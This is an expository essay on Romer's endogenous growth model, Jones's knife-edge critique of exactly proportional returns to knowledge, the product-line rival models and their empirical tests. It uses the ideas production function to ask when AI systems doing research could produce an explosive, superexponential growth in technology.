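# The knife-edge critique of Romer-style growth models and what it means for claims of an AI explosion

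## How new ideas drive growth in Romer's model

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1990) explains long-run growth by the discovery of new ideas. In its model, technology improves at a steady pace only if one percent more knowledge makes researchers exactly one percent more productive. Growth fades if the effect is slightly weaker and speeds up without limit if it is slightly stronger. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones raised the knife-edge critique, objecting that such an exact value is an unlikely special case. He proposed models in which one percent more knowledge makes researchers less than one percent more productive.

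The dispute bears on claims of an AI explosion, in which AI systems do research that yields better AI systems and progress then feeds on itself. If this requires knowledge to have exactly proportional or better returns, Jones's objection counts against the explosion as well. Whether it requires such returns depends largely on whether anyone can increase the number of researchers, which is slow with people but may be quick with AI systems.

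Romer was responding to Robert Solow's 1956 model, in which saving pays for machines and machines raise output. Parker (2014) explains in *Theories of Endogenous Growth* that because each extra machine adds less output than the one before, growth in income per person eventually stops unless technology improves for reasons outside the model. Romer made technological progress part of his model. Firms pay for research because a patent lets them profit from the result, so the pace of invention depends on people's decisions.

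### Ideas and objects

Much of Romer's model follows from a distinction between what Jones (2019) calls ideas and objects in *Paul Romer*, a review of the work for which Romer shared the Nobel prize. Objects, such as a machine, a gallon of petrol or an hour of a doctor's time, can't be used by one person while another is using them. An idea is a set of instructions for doing something with objects. For example, parents can save a child with severe diarrhoea by giving it water with some salts and a little sugar in the right proportions. Each child needs its own salts and sugar, but any number of parents can use the same formula at once, which is why economists call ideas nonrival.

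Because a design is nonrival, a firm that doubles all its inputs can more than double its output. Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year in a factory with 100 workers. To double its output, the firm can build a second factory and hire another 100 workers, without paying engineers to design the drive again. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time, and 20,000 hours had produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make three times the original amount of storage from twice the inputs.

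F(A, X) is the output that an economy gets from ideas A and objects X. Copying every factory doubles output without any new ideas, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X), which economists call constant returns to objects. If better ideas raise output at all, then doubling both ideas and objects more than doubles output, so F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). Ideas and objects together therefore have increasing returns.

Because ideas are nonrival, living standards depend on the total stock of ideas rather than the stock per person. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with the code for a spreadsheet. A computer makes one worker more productive, so a million workers need a million computers. A programmer writes the spreadsheet once, and all million can use it. Average income can therefore keep growing as long as the stock of ideas does, but nonrivalry alone does not determine how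 fast that stock grows.

### The ideas production function

The equation that does settle it is the ideas production function:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Its symbols are easier to follow with a case in mind, such as a test kitchen that invents recipes.

- A is the stock of knowledge, here the number of recipes already in the kitchen's book, and dA/dt is the number of new recipes per year.
- L is research input, the number of cooks at work on new recipes.
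- δ is a constant for how productive the work is in general. A kitchen with better ovens has a higher δ.
- λ measures returns to parallel research. If twice as many cooks find twice as many recipes in a year, λ is 1. If some of them spend the week inventing the same cake, λ is below 1.
- φ measures returns to knowledge, that is, how far the existing book helps with the next recipe.

The whole dispute is about the last exponent, φ. When φ is above zero, old recipes make cooks more productive, perhaps because a new sauce starts from an old one. When φ is below zero, the easy recipes have gone and each new one takes more work than the last. When φ is between 0 and 1, each new recipe gets easier to invent as the book grows, but expanding the book by a given percentage gets harder. Suppose φ = 0.5 and the book grows fourfold. Each cook now invents twice as many recipes a year, but a one percent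 addition to the book is four times as many recipes, so it takes the same kitchen twice as long.

Romer set both exponents to 1. The equation becomes dA/dt = δLA, and dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology:

(dA/dt)/A = δL

The growth rate of technology does not depend on the stock of knowledge. A constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever, because their productivity rises in proportion to the knowledge they can build on. In Romer's example, an engineer today has the same schooling as one a century ago and is more productive only because of the designs others have produced since. Patents do not prevent this learning, because the owner of a patented widget can stop rivals from making it but not from reading the patent and using what they learn in a different invention.

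(The L of the equation corresponds to what Romer writes as H_A, the human capital at work in research, which he measures by education and training. He keeps the letter L for plain labour, and in his model plain labour has no effect on the growth rate.)

The formula δL also implies a scale effect. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, then 2,000 produce permanent growth of 4 percent. The effect is even stronger in the full model, where people choose between research and manufacturing. Doubling the economy's total human capital more than doubles the growth rate, because a larger share of it moves into research. An economy with too little human capital does no research and does not grow. Romer concluded that two identical countries that merge their economies grow faster than either did alone, and that a large population by itself is no substitute for merging. The scale effect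 is a strong prediction, and Jones's evidence against the model begins with it.

Romer wrote that linearity in A (φ = 1) allows growth without end, so that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose it because it made the algebra tractable and because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing. He also thought that assumptions about a far future, with A very large, had little bearing on his question of how other variables affect the growth rate. In his view, theory of this kind could not settle whether research opportunities would eventually peter out, which was an empirical question. If they did, he wrote, knowledge would keep raising manufacturing wages proportionally but would raise research productivity less than proportionally, so people would leave research and growth would slow.

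### Three shapes of growth

Romer's remark can be made exact with the number of researchers held constant, which isolates the effect of φ. Write c for the constant δL^λ, so that dA/dt = cA^φ. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = cA^(φ−1)

As A rises, g falls if φ is below 1, stays put if φ equals 1, and rises if φ is above 1. Solving the equation shows how quickly. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, then t years later it is

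g(t) = g₀ / (1 + (1 − φ) g₀ t)

For φ below 1, the denominator grows steadily and the growth rate shrinks towards zero. Technology still improves without limit, but far more slowly than under exponential growth. With φ = 0.5, for example, it eventually rises with the square of time. At φ = 1 the second term is zero and growth is exponential. For φ above 1 the denominator shrinks and reaches zero at the date t = 1/((φ − 1)g₀), when the growth rate and the level of technology both become infinite, which is called a finite-time singularity.

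Suppose that technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year:

| φ | Growth rate after 50 years | Growth rate after 90 years | Technology after 90 years (start = 1) | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 3.6 | growth fades towards zero |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 6.0 | 2% for ever |
| 1.5 | 4% | 20% | 100 | infinite in year 100 |

Parker describes the three cases as self-limiting, self-sustaining and explosive growth. φ = 1 is called a knife-edge condition because growth is self-sustaining only at that exact value and is qualitatively different on either side of it. But the difference can take a very long time to show. With φ = 0.99 and the same start, growth takes 5,000 years to fall from 2 percent to 1 percent, and with φ = 1.01 the singularity is 5,000 years away.

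### What an AI explosion would mean in this model

The idea of an AI explosion is older than Romer's model and came from outside economics. The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the key passage at the start of his own analysis, *The Singularity* (2010).

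The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Good's premises imply a sequence of ever better machines, but they don't determine the size of the steps or the time between them. If the second machine is 10 percent better than the first, the third 5 percent better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 percent better than the first. Whether a sequence of improvements explodes or levels off depends on how strongly each improvement helps with the next. The same question applies to the stock of knowledge in the ideas production function. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has likewise recast Good's argument as one about the growth rates that follow when a mind reinvests its abilities in improving itself.

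Writers use "explosion" to mean several things, which the growth model helps distinguish. AI might bring a one-off speed-up, for example through a new research tool that doubles δ. In Romer's case, growth then rises from 2 percent to 4 percent and stays there, so technology doubles about every 17 years instead of every 35. With φ = 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, growth also jumps to 4 percent but falls back to 2 percent after 50 years. Either speed-up would matter a great deal to the people living through it, but the growth rate does not keep rising after the initial jump.

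In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising without limit. Romer's equation produces such growth whenever the number of researchers keeps growing. If L rises by 1 percent a year and φ is 1, the growth rate δL also rises by 1 percent a year, from 2 percent now to 4 percent in 70 years and 8 percent in 140. Hammond and Rodríguez-Clare (1993) noted in *On Endogenizing Long-Run Growth*, a survey of the new theories, that population growth could make output explode in Romer's model. Even so, technology on this path is finite at every date.

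A finite-time singularity is a stronger claim still. Chalmers gives an example that goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a 1996 article by Yudkowsky, who later disowned it. In it, computer speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once the designers are programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The argument assumes φ = 1 in the growth equation, since each year of work adds the same percentage to computer speed however fast computers already are. It also assumes that research input rises in proportion to A, because faster computers get through more work. The right-hand side is then proportional to A × A, as it would be with φ = 2 and constant research input.

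As Chalmers notes, no physical process reaches infinity, so an equation with a singularity must stop describing the world before the singularity's date, perhaps because energy or chips run short. He defines an intelligence explosion as a process in which machines build better machines until they are far beyond human intelligence, which doesn't require anything to become infinite. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the claim similarly: intelligence grows at a rapidly accelerating rate until artificial agents are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them. The closest counterpart in the growth model, and the most useful meaning of "AI explosion" here, is superexponential growth that lasts long enough to multiply technology many times over. A singularity would be enough to produce such growth, but it isn't necessary.

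AI departs from Romer's assumption that human capital is fixed. He made that assumption partly because people have finite lives and can spend only so many years learning. Anyone can copy a design for almost nothing, he noted, whereas training a second person to add costs as much as training the first. But an AI system's ability to do research is software, so another researcher costs only as much as running another copy, and better technology can lower that cost. The L in the equation then rises with A, and an explosion may be possible even with φ below 1.

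## Why Jones rejected exactly proportional returns to knowledge

Romer treated the value of φ as an empirical question, and Jones investigated it in two papers. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones 1995) checked the predictions of Romer's model, and of others built like it, against a century of growth data. *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits those data.

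Jones had two objections to setting φ at exactly 1, which are easy to confuse because both lead to φ below 1. The theoretical objection is that nothing we know about research implies this exact value, and at any other value a fixed number of researchers no longer produces permanent steady growth. The empirical objection is that if φ were 1, the growth rate would rise in proportion to the number of researchers, and in the data it did not. This second objection also counts against values some way below 1, whereas the first applies only to the exact value.

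### An exact value without an argument for it

In the lecture note *Robustness issues and scale effects*, Groth (2016) points out that the copied-factory argument for constant returns to objects has no counterpart for the inputs that research itself produces. Doubling the recipes in a kitchen's book requires new recipes, not a second copy of the book, and the new recipes might help the cooks with their next invention a great deal, a little or not at all. φ = 1 is therefore one value in a continuous range. According to Groth, the lack of a theoretical argument for that value, together with strong empirical doubts, led Jones to work with φ below 1.

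Growth is fully endogenous when it continues without support from anything outside the model, as in Romer's case. It is semi-endogenous when it comes from research but continues only if some outside quantity, usually population, keeps growing. Groth warns that the names can mislead because "fully endogenous" sounds like the deeper theory, although the two versions differ only in the value of one parameter.

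A year before Jones's papers, Solow raised a similar objection to a different family of models, the "AK" models, in which output is proportional to capital. Capital here can include skills and knowledge as well as machines. In these models, an economy that invests a fixed share of its output grows at a constant rate forever. The economist Robert Lucas had already noted that slightly diminishing returns would end this growth. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, added that slightly increasing returns would be just as damaging, because growth would keep accelerating.

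In Solow's example, output equals capital raised to the power 1.05. A 20 percent increase in capital then raises output by a little more than 21 percent, which is so close to constant returns that Solow thought the difference might not show up in the data. If a country such as Germany or France, which Solow used as examples, invests a tenth of its output and starts with capital worth about one year's output, its output becomes infinite after 1/(0.1 × 0.05) = 200 years.

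Solow meant the date only as an illustration. He wanted to answer the objection that an explosion in the distant future does not undermine the model. With his figures, an explosion a million years away requires an exponent of 1.00001, which no one could distinguish from 1. He wrote that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect returns that close to constant.

Solow was more hopeful about Romer's 1990 model because it tried to explain innovation itself, but he saw the same danger there. More research makes growth permanently faster if each innovation raises productivity by a given percentage, but it produces only a one-time jump if each innovation raises productivity by a given amount. Solow did not claim to know which assumption was better, but he objected that growth theorists who chose the first had built their conclusion into the model and then appeared to discover it.

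The same small deviation takes longer to matter in the ideas production function. Hold the number of researchers fixed, set λ to 1 and let technology start out growing at 2 percent a year. With φ = 1.05, technology becomes infinite after 1/(0.05 × 0.02) = 1,000 years. With φ = 0.95, growth takes the same 1,000 years to fall to 1 percent. (Solow's date comes sooner because his figures imply that capital is growing at 10 percent a year at the start. If the capital were worth three years' output instead of one, his 200 years would become 600.)

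After one century, the three cases still look much alike. Growth is 1.8 percent a year with φ = 0.95, 2 percent with φ = 1 and 2.2 percent with φ = 1.05, and technology has improved 6.7-fold, 7.4-fold and 8.2-fold respectively. The cases diverge sharply only over much longer periods, so the theoretical objection is strong against the claim that growth can go on forever but much weaker against using Romer's model for the next few decades. Groth accepts that a model with φ = 1 can be a fair approximation if the true value is close enough, but he tentatively thinks the true value usually has to be closer to 1 than the evidence warrants.

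### The scale effect that did not appear

Jones imagines an economist in 1929 who has good data on American income per person since 1880. Assuming constant growth, the economist fits a straight line to the logarithm of income and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75 percent from 1929 to 1987.

We can use this steadiness to test any model in which a permanent rise in some quantity permanently raises growth. Since growth has not changed much, such a model can be right only if that quantity has not changed much or something else has cancelled its effect. In Romer's model the quantity is the number of researchers, L, because technology grows at the rate δL.

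Jones measured L as the number of scientists and engineers working in research and development. He compared it with the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from increases in capital and labour.

| Country | Scientists and engineers in R&D | Trend in productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| United States | under 200,000 in 1950, almost 1 million by the late 1980s | no clear trend |
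| Japan | about 120,000 in 1965, over 400,000 in 1987 | falling |
| France | strong rise from 1965 | falling |
| Germany | strong rise from 1965 | no clear trend |

Inflation-adjusted research spending followed much the same path as the number of researchers. Jones concluded that the predicted link between research and growth was "wildly at odds with empirical evidence".

Under Romer's formula, a fivefold rise in researchers produces a fivefold rise in growth, so if technology grew at 2 percent a year in 1950, it should have been growing at 10 percent by the late 1980s. Jones's data on American growth are noisy, but they rule out a rise that large. His 95 percent confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88 points. Growth might have doubled without the test detecting it.

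The same calculation shows how far the empirical objection applies to values of φ other than 1. Suppose again that technology initially grows at 2 percent and λ is 1. The table gives the growth rate after 38 years, roughly the span of Jones's American data, for a fixed number of researchers and for a number that rises fivefold at a steady rate.

| φ | Growth after 38 years, researchers fixed | Growth after 38 years, researchers up fivefold |
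|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.1% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.95 | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| 0 | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| −1.1 | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Nobody could distinguish the first three rows in real data if the number of researchers were fixed, but with five times as many researchers, all three predict growth far above anything the United States experienced. Assuming that φ is close to 1, rather than exactly 1, therefore doesn't rescue Romer's model. If the counts measure research input correctly, growth stays at 2 percent only when φ is about −1.1, which means that each new idea makes the next one harder to find.

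Ideas cross borders, so American growth may depend on Japanese research as well, and counting only American researchers could mismeasure the relevant research effort. Jones replies that the number of researchers was rising in all four countries, so their combined number was rising too. Adding more countries would probably not change that trend.

The estimate of −1.1 for φ may also be too low because, as Solow remarked, much improvement has little to do with formal research. Production workers, process engineers and customers suggest small changes that add up. If formal researchers make up only part of the effort that improves technology, total effort may have grown less than fivefold, which would imply a higher φ. But this is a weaker defence of φ = 1, which would require total effort to have stayed roughly constant. Jones notes that the labour force as a whole was also growing exponentially.

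Jones did find that average growth was significantly higher after the Second World War than before 1930 in six of 14 other rich economies: Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. He attributes most of this to recovery, since the war had badly affected all of these countries except Australia, and new machinery is especially productive where little machinery is left. Recovery explains Japan's growth better than a scale effect does, because growth there jumped after the war and then declined for decades while the number of Japanese researchers more than tripled.

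It is also possible that some other force kept reducing research productivity just fast enough to hide the scale effect. In the equation, δ would have to fall about as fast as L rises. Jones found this kind of repair ad hoc and "intellectually unpleasant". A coincidence might offset a small change in some policy, but only an equally persistent force in the opposite direction could offset exponential growth in research.

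The same paper separately tests the AK models. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in equipment rose from just over 4 percent of output to more than 7 percent in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, yet growth did not rise. Jones estimated that a permanent increase in investment affects growth for at most eight to ten years. *A Defense of AK Growth Models* disputes this result with data that go back to the nineteenth century and show a strong positive relationship between investment and growth. That reply concerns investment, so it does not affect the evidence on researchers.

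### Growth when φ is below 1

Jones kept most of Romer's model, including the firms that do research for profit, but changed the exponent on existing knowledge. This removes the scale effect on growth and gives a new formula for the long-run growth rate, which can be derived in three steps.

Start with the ideas production function, dA/dt = δL^λA^φ, and divide both sides by A. The growth rate of technology, g, is

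g = δL^λ / A^(1−φ)

On a balanced growth path, g is constant, so the top and bottom of the fraction on the right must grow at the same percentage rate. If research input L grows at rate n, L^λ grows at λn. If A grows at rate g, A^(1−φ) grows at (1 − φ)g.

Finally, set the two rates equal, λn = (1 − φ)g, and solve for g:

g = λn / (1 − φ)

For example, if the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, λ is 1, and φ is 0.5, then technology grows by 2 percent a year. Long-run growth is slower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work (lower λ) or when ideas become harder to find more quickly (lower φ). The long-run rate does not depend on the constant δ, so a general improvement in research productivity does not change it.

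With φ below 1 and n above zero, the economy moves towards this rate wherever it starts. If technology grows faster than this rate, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top, so growth slows. The reverse happens if technology grows more slowly. At φ = 1 the bottom of the fraction is always 1, so g rises with L and no balanced growth path exists while the number of researchers is growing. The model therefore avoids the knife edge in φ, but growth fades unless n is positive.

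The growth rate of research input, n, can exceed population growth for a while because a larger share of people go into research. That share can't exceed 100 percent, so in the long run the number of human researchers grows no faster than the number of humans. In Jones's model, long-run growth in income per person therefore depends on population growth. The relevant population is that of all the countries that produce knowledge, since ideas spread between them, so the formula does not predict that one country can grow faster than its neighbours by having more children.

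In his 2021 review, Jones considered whether better researchers could substitute for more researchers. If each year of education makes a researcher 5 percent more productive, giving everyone 20 years of education raises research productivity once, but it doesn't make each generation more productive than the last. For skills to grow exponentially in the kind of model Lucas proposed, a child whose parents have twice as much human capital must learn twice as much per hour of school. Jones sees essentially no evidence for this, and it would be another exact proportion like the one he rejected in research.

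#### Why policy changes the level of income

A government research subsidy can permanently raise the growth rate in Romer's model. In Jones's model, it raises growth only for a time before the long-run rate returns to λn/(1 − φ), although the economy remains richer than it would have been without the subsidy.

In the example with 2 percent growth, suppose a subsidy doubles the share of workers in research overnight. L doubles, so growth jumps from 2 percent to 4 percent. The number of researchers isn't growing fast enough to sustain that rate, so growth begins to fall. It reaches 3 percent after 40 years and about 2.5 percent after 100.

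The eventual gain comes from solving the growth equation for A on the balanced path:

A = (δL^λ / g)^(1/(1−φ))

At a given growth rate, A is proportional to L raised to the power λ/(1 − φ). This exponent is r, the returns to research effort. In the example r is 2, so doubling research input eventually makes technology four times as good as it would otherwise have been. If φ were −2 instead, r would be one third, and the same doubling would make technology only 26 percent better.

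Economists call this a level effect, and it can be large. In the example with φ = 0.5, technology improves about 20-fold over the first century with the subsidy and 7.4-fold without it. If growth had stayed at 4 percent, as it would after the same change in Romer's model, the improvement would have been 55-fold. Groth also stresses that the temporary effects on growth can last a long time. The subsidy still can't raise the growth rate permanently.

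Population size also has a level effect. In Jones's model with φ between 0 and 1, if two closed economies differ only in population size and their populations grow at the same rate, the larger one has a higher income but does not grow faster. Groth reports that most economists reject the idea that a larger population raises the growth rate, but that they are more divided on whether it raises the level of income. He thinks it probably does, at least until crowding and limited natural resources outweigh the benefit.

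Many economists had hoped that endogenous growth theory would show how policy can raise long-run growth, but after Jones changed the exponent, ordinary policies could no longer do so in the model. Jones suggested that this might be an advantage. Nothing that happened in the United States over a century appears to have changed its growth rate permanently, so a model with this property may fit the evidence better.

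#### Steady growth from rising effort

In the new model, only population growth sustains income growth in the long run, so it is puzzling that American income kept growing steadily while research and education expanded much faster than the population. A model with level effects predicts that growth will speed up temporarily after each expansion and then slow down, but the American record shows neither change very clearly.

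Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, answers that the expansions came one after another. The share of American workers doing research and development rose from about 0.25 percent in 1950 to about 0.75 percent in 1993. Over a similar period, the share of adults who had completed high school rose from under 25 percent to over 80 percent. Each increase raised growth temporarily, and the next came before the effect had faded, so together they could hold growth at a constant rate above its long-run value.

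Jones estimated that such temporary effects, including those of a rising research share in other countries, accounted for more than 80 percent of American growth between 1950 and 1993, and world population growth for less than 20 percent. This explanation requires that research and education expanded quite evenly for decades, which is something of a coincidence, but it doesn't require a hidden force that cancels their effects. It also implies that growth will slow once the share of people in research stops rising, unless something else increases research input.

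### Research productivity in chips and in the whole economy

φ = 1 can still be defended against evidence from national counts of researchers. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product may have no more researchers than before. Rival models without the scale effect depend on this idea. Evidence on a single product can avoid this problem.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, gathered such evidence for a range of industries, products and firms, as well as for the American economy as a whole. They split the growth rate of technology into two factors:

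growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

In Romer's model, research productivity, the ratio of the growth rate to research effort, is the constant δ. The study therefore tracks this ratio over time to check whether it stays constant. Across a broad range of cases, the study found that research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply.

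Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. From the early 1970s, this meant growth of about 35 percent a year. The study's measure of research included work at firms such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC, and at older ones such as Fairchild Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. By the end of the period, doubling the density of chips in two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Growth stayed at about 35 percent a year, but if φ and λ had both been 1, the extra researchers would have raised it 18-fold, to about 630 percent.

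These figures give a rough estimate of φ. If λ is 1, research input must rise in proportion to A^(1−φ) to keep growth constant. Between 1971 and 2010, chip density doubled about 20 times, a roughly million-fold increase, while the research needed for the next doubling rose 18-fold. A million raised to the power 0.21 is about 18, so 1 − φ is about 0.2 and φ is about 0.8.

For the whole American economy, the estimate of 1 − φ is about 3.1, again with λ set to 1. Jones rounds this to 3, which puts φ at about −2. Productivity growth has been stable or falling since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has multiplied. Each doubling of productivity in the whole economy raises the research needed to sustain the same growth rate about eightfold, compared with an increase of about 15 percent for each doubling of chip density.

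The 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips accompanied a millionfold improvement in the technology, so on its own it may wrongly suggest severe exhaustion. Chips are quite close to Romer's case, unlike the economy as a whole, which is far from it. Testing whether growth in either could explode requires λ/(1 − φ) and an account of how research input grows.

These estimates depend on the assumed value of λ. If researchers duplicate each other's work enough that λ is 0.5, the estimates of 1 − φ halve, to about 0.1 for chips and 1.5 for the economy. But no plausible amount of duplication brings φ to 1. With φ = 1 and a constant δ, growth is proportional to L^λ, so growth can stay constant while the number of researchers rises only if λ is zero, which would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing.

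The cause of the fall in research productivity is harder to establish. In Jones's equation, the growing stock of knowledge causes it, perhaps because researchers find the easier ideas first. But heavier regulation or worse management of research could produce the same pattern by lowering δ year after year. Knowledge has grown steadily, so its effect is hard to separate statistically from that of anything else that changed steadily over the same decades. The cause matters for forecasts because a government or a firm might reverse a decline in δ, whereas a decline in productivity caused by the growing stock of knowledge would continue as long as technology improves.

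## The defence of fully endogenous growth, and whether every growth model needs an exact condition

Jones's counts of researchers do not show what the additional researchers were working on. If they spread out over a growing number of products, growth could have stayed constant even with φ equal to 1. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Peter Howitt published models based on this idea in 1998 and 1999.

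*Growth Without Scale Effects* (Young 1995), an early version of his paper, gives the example of contraceptives. A wider range of types makes the average user better off, but each type needs its own research to keep improving. A larger market can therefore fund more research in total without making any type improve faster.

### Research per product line

Let P be the population and s the share of people who do research, so that research input L is sP. The economy has B product lines, and each line has its own stock of knowledge, which grows as in Romer's model with φ and λ both equal to 1. Only the researchers who work on a line improve it, and each line has L/B of them. Technology in each line then grows at the rate

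g = δL/B = δsP/B

Suppose that the number of product lines depends on the population according to B = P^β. Substituting this gives

g = δsP^(1−β)

The product-line models set β to 1, so the number of lines rises in proportion to the population. P then drops out, leaving g = δs. A larger population no longer makes growth faster, but a larger share of people in research still does.

For example, suppose that 1,000 researchers work on ten product lines and each line improves by 2 percent a year. If the population doubles, 2,000 researchers work on 20 lines, so each line still has 100 researchers and improves by 2 percent. If a subsidy doubles the share of people in research instead, 2,000 researchers work on the original ten lines, and growth rises to 4 percent permanently. In Jones's model, the same subsidy raises growth only temporarily.

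Population growth still raises income per person, because people gain from having more products to choose from. If one percent more product lines raise income per person by κ percent, and the population grows at rate n, income per person grows at the rate κβn + δsP^(1−β). When β equals 1, a larger population makes people richer without making their income grow faster. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that the models in papers with "without scale effects" in their titles therefore still have a scale effect on the level of income.

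### The exact condition in product proliferation

In the same paper, Jones also objects that the model needs β to equal exactly 1, in addition to φ = 1. If β is below 1, product lines multiply more slowly than people, so the number of researchers per line keeps rising and growth rises with it, as in Romer's model. If β is above 1, researchers are spread ever more thinly across product lines, and improvement within each line fades to nothing. Growth then comes only from increasing variety, which depends on population growth.

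If φ can also differ from 1, the growth rate within each line becomes g = δsP^(1−β)/A^(1−φ), where A is the knowledge in one line. With a growing population, the possible long-run outcomes are:

| | β below 1 | β = 1 | β above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ below 1 | steady growth, set by population growth | steady growth, set by population growth | steady growth, set by population growth |
| φ = 1 | growth keeps rising | steady growth, which policy can change | steady growth, set by population growth |
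| φ above 1 | explosion | explosion | explosion or steady growth, depending on the starting point |

Only the middle cell gives the result the product-line models were meant to produce. But as with φ, small departures from β = 1 take a long time to matter. With β = 0.9 and population growth of 1 percent a year, the number of researchers per line rises by 0.1 percent a year. If growth starts at 2 percent, it reaches 2.2 percent after a century and 4 percent after about 700 years.

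Li (2002), in *Growth and scale effects*, found a more general problem by letting the two kinds of research help each other. Some researchers invent new products and others improve existing ones, and discoveries of either kind may be useful to both groups. On a balanced growth path, the argument that gave Jones's formula now applies to each kind of research separately. It gives two equations for the growth rate of the number of products, g_B, and the growth rate of their quality, g_A:

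n = (1 − a₁)g_B + (1 − a₂)g_A

n = (1 − b₁)g_B + (1 − b₂)g_A

The top equation is for research on new products, and the bottom one is for research on quality. The coefficients a₁ and b₁ measure how much the existing range of products helps each kind of research, while a₂ and b₂ measure how much existing quality helps.

Two different equations normally determine the two growth rates, which then depend only on n and the four coefficients. The share of people in research doesn't appear, so a subsidy can't change long-run growth. Policy can affect long-run growth only if the two equations are identical, which requires a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂. The product-line models satisfy these conditions with a₁ = b₁ = 0 and a₂ = b₂ = 1. Both equations then reduce to n = g_B, and g_A is free to respond to policy.

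Suppose we change only the quality equation, slightly, to b₁ = 0.1 and b₂ = 0.9. Then g_A must equal n in the long run, whatever the government does. If quality starts growing at 2 percent a year and the population grows at 1 percent, growth in quality eventually falls to 1 percent, but it takes about 400 years to fall even to 1.5 percent.

Technology can improve in more than two ways. Computers, for example, have gained faster chips, larger memories and flatter screens. Li showed that with k kinds of research, policy can affect long-run growth only if at least k exact conditions hold. Describing technology more realistically therefore makes fully endogenous growth a more special case.

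Li nevertheless thought it premature to conclude that growth is semi-endogenous in general. The calculation takes the coefficients as given, but firms do research partly to be able to use what others have discovered, so incentives may influence how much knowledge spreads. Some economic force might even push the coefficients towards the exact values. Groth (2010), in *A review of innovation-based growth models*, describes a model by Peretto and Sjak Smulders in which products become less alike as they multiply, so researchers on one product learn less from the others. This could explain why a₁ and b₁ approach zero, but not why a₂ = b₂ = 1.

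### Testing the two families on American data

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, tested both kinds of model on American data from 1950 to 2000. For productivity growth to stay constant in Jones's model, research input must grow at a constant rate, whereas in the product-line models the country only has to spend a constant share of its resources on research.

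Productivity growth averaged 1.4 percent a year and had no significant trend. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom combined kept rising, but its growth rate fell by about 0.14 percentage points each year. By the end of the century, that rate was less than a third of what it had been in the early 1950s. By contrast, American research spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of GDP in every year from 1957 to 2000. These trends favour the product-line models.

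Ha and Howitt also ran two formal tests. Jones's model implies that the logarithms of research input and productivity are cointegrated, which means that each may drift over time but some fixed combination of them does not. The first test found no evidence of cointegration. The product-line models imply that research input relative to the size of the economy does not drift, and all seven measures of this ratio passed the second test.

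In the other test, Ha and Howitt fitted each model to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and used it to predict productivity up to 2000, given what actually happened to research. On average, the forecast errors of Jones's model were almost twice as large as the other model's, because it kept predicting a slowdown while growth was rising. Over the whole period, though, neither model fitted the data much better than a straight line.

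The results depend heavily on how one measures research. Along the fitted trend, researchers roughly doubled as a share of American workers over the half-century, so growth should also have doubled if it is proportional to this share. When space and defence research is excluded, research spending rose considerably as a share of GDP, while the growth rate of the research workforce did not fall significantly. Ha and Howitt concede that these civilian trends fit Jones's model better. They object that excluding space and defence would discard more than half of all research in some years, and that modern computing and aeronautics grew partly out of defence research. Jones's model still forecast worse than the fully endogenous model when they used the civilian figures.

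Suppose that in Jones's model φ is −2, λ is 1, and the combined research workforce of the five countries follows its fitted trend, with growth slowing from about 8 percent a year in 1950 to just over 1 percent in 2000. If technology growth starts at 1.4 percent, the model predicts that it rises to about 1.9 percent in the late 1960s and falls to about 1.2 percent by 2000. Actual growth did roughly the opposite, falling until 1975 and then recovering. This counts against the model, but the predicted changes are small compared with the noise in fifty years of data from one country. Jones's confidence interval for the change in average growth between two long periods was more than three percentage points wide.

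Ha and Howitt do not regard any of their tests as decisive. They also tested a combined model in which β and φ could take any value, and most of the estimates fell outside the range that Jones's model allows. But some were also far from β = 1. Using the research workforce of the five countries and American employment, they estimated β at 2.09 (standard error 0.34), more than three standard errors above 1.

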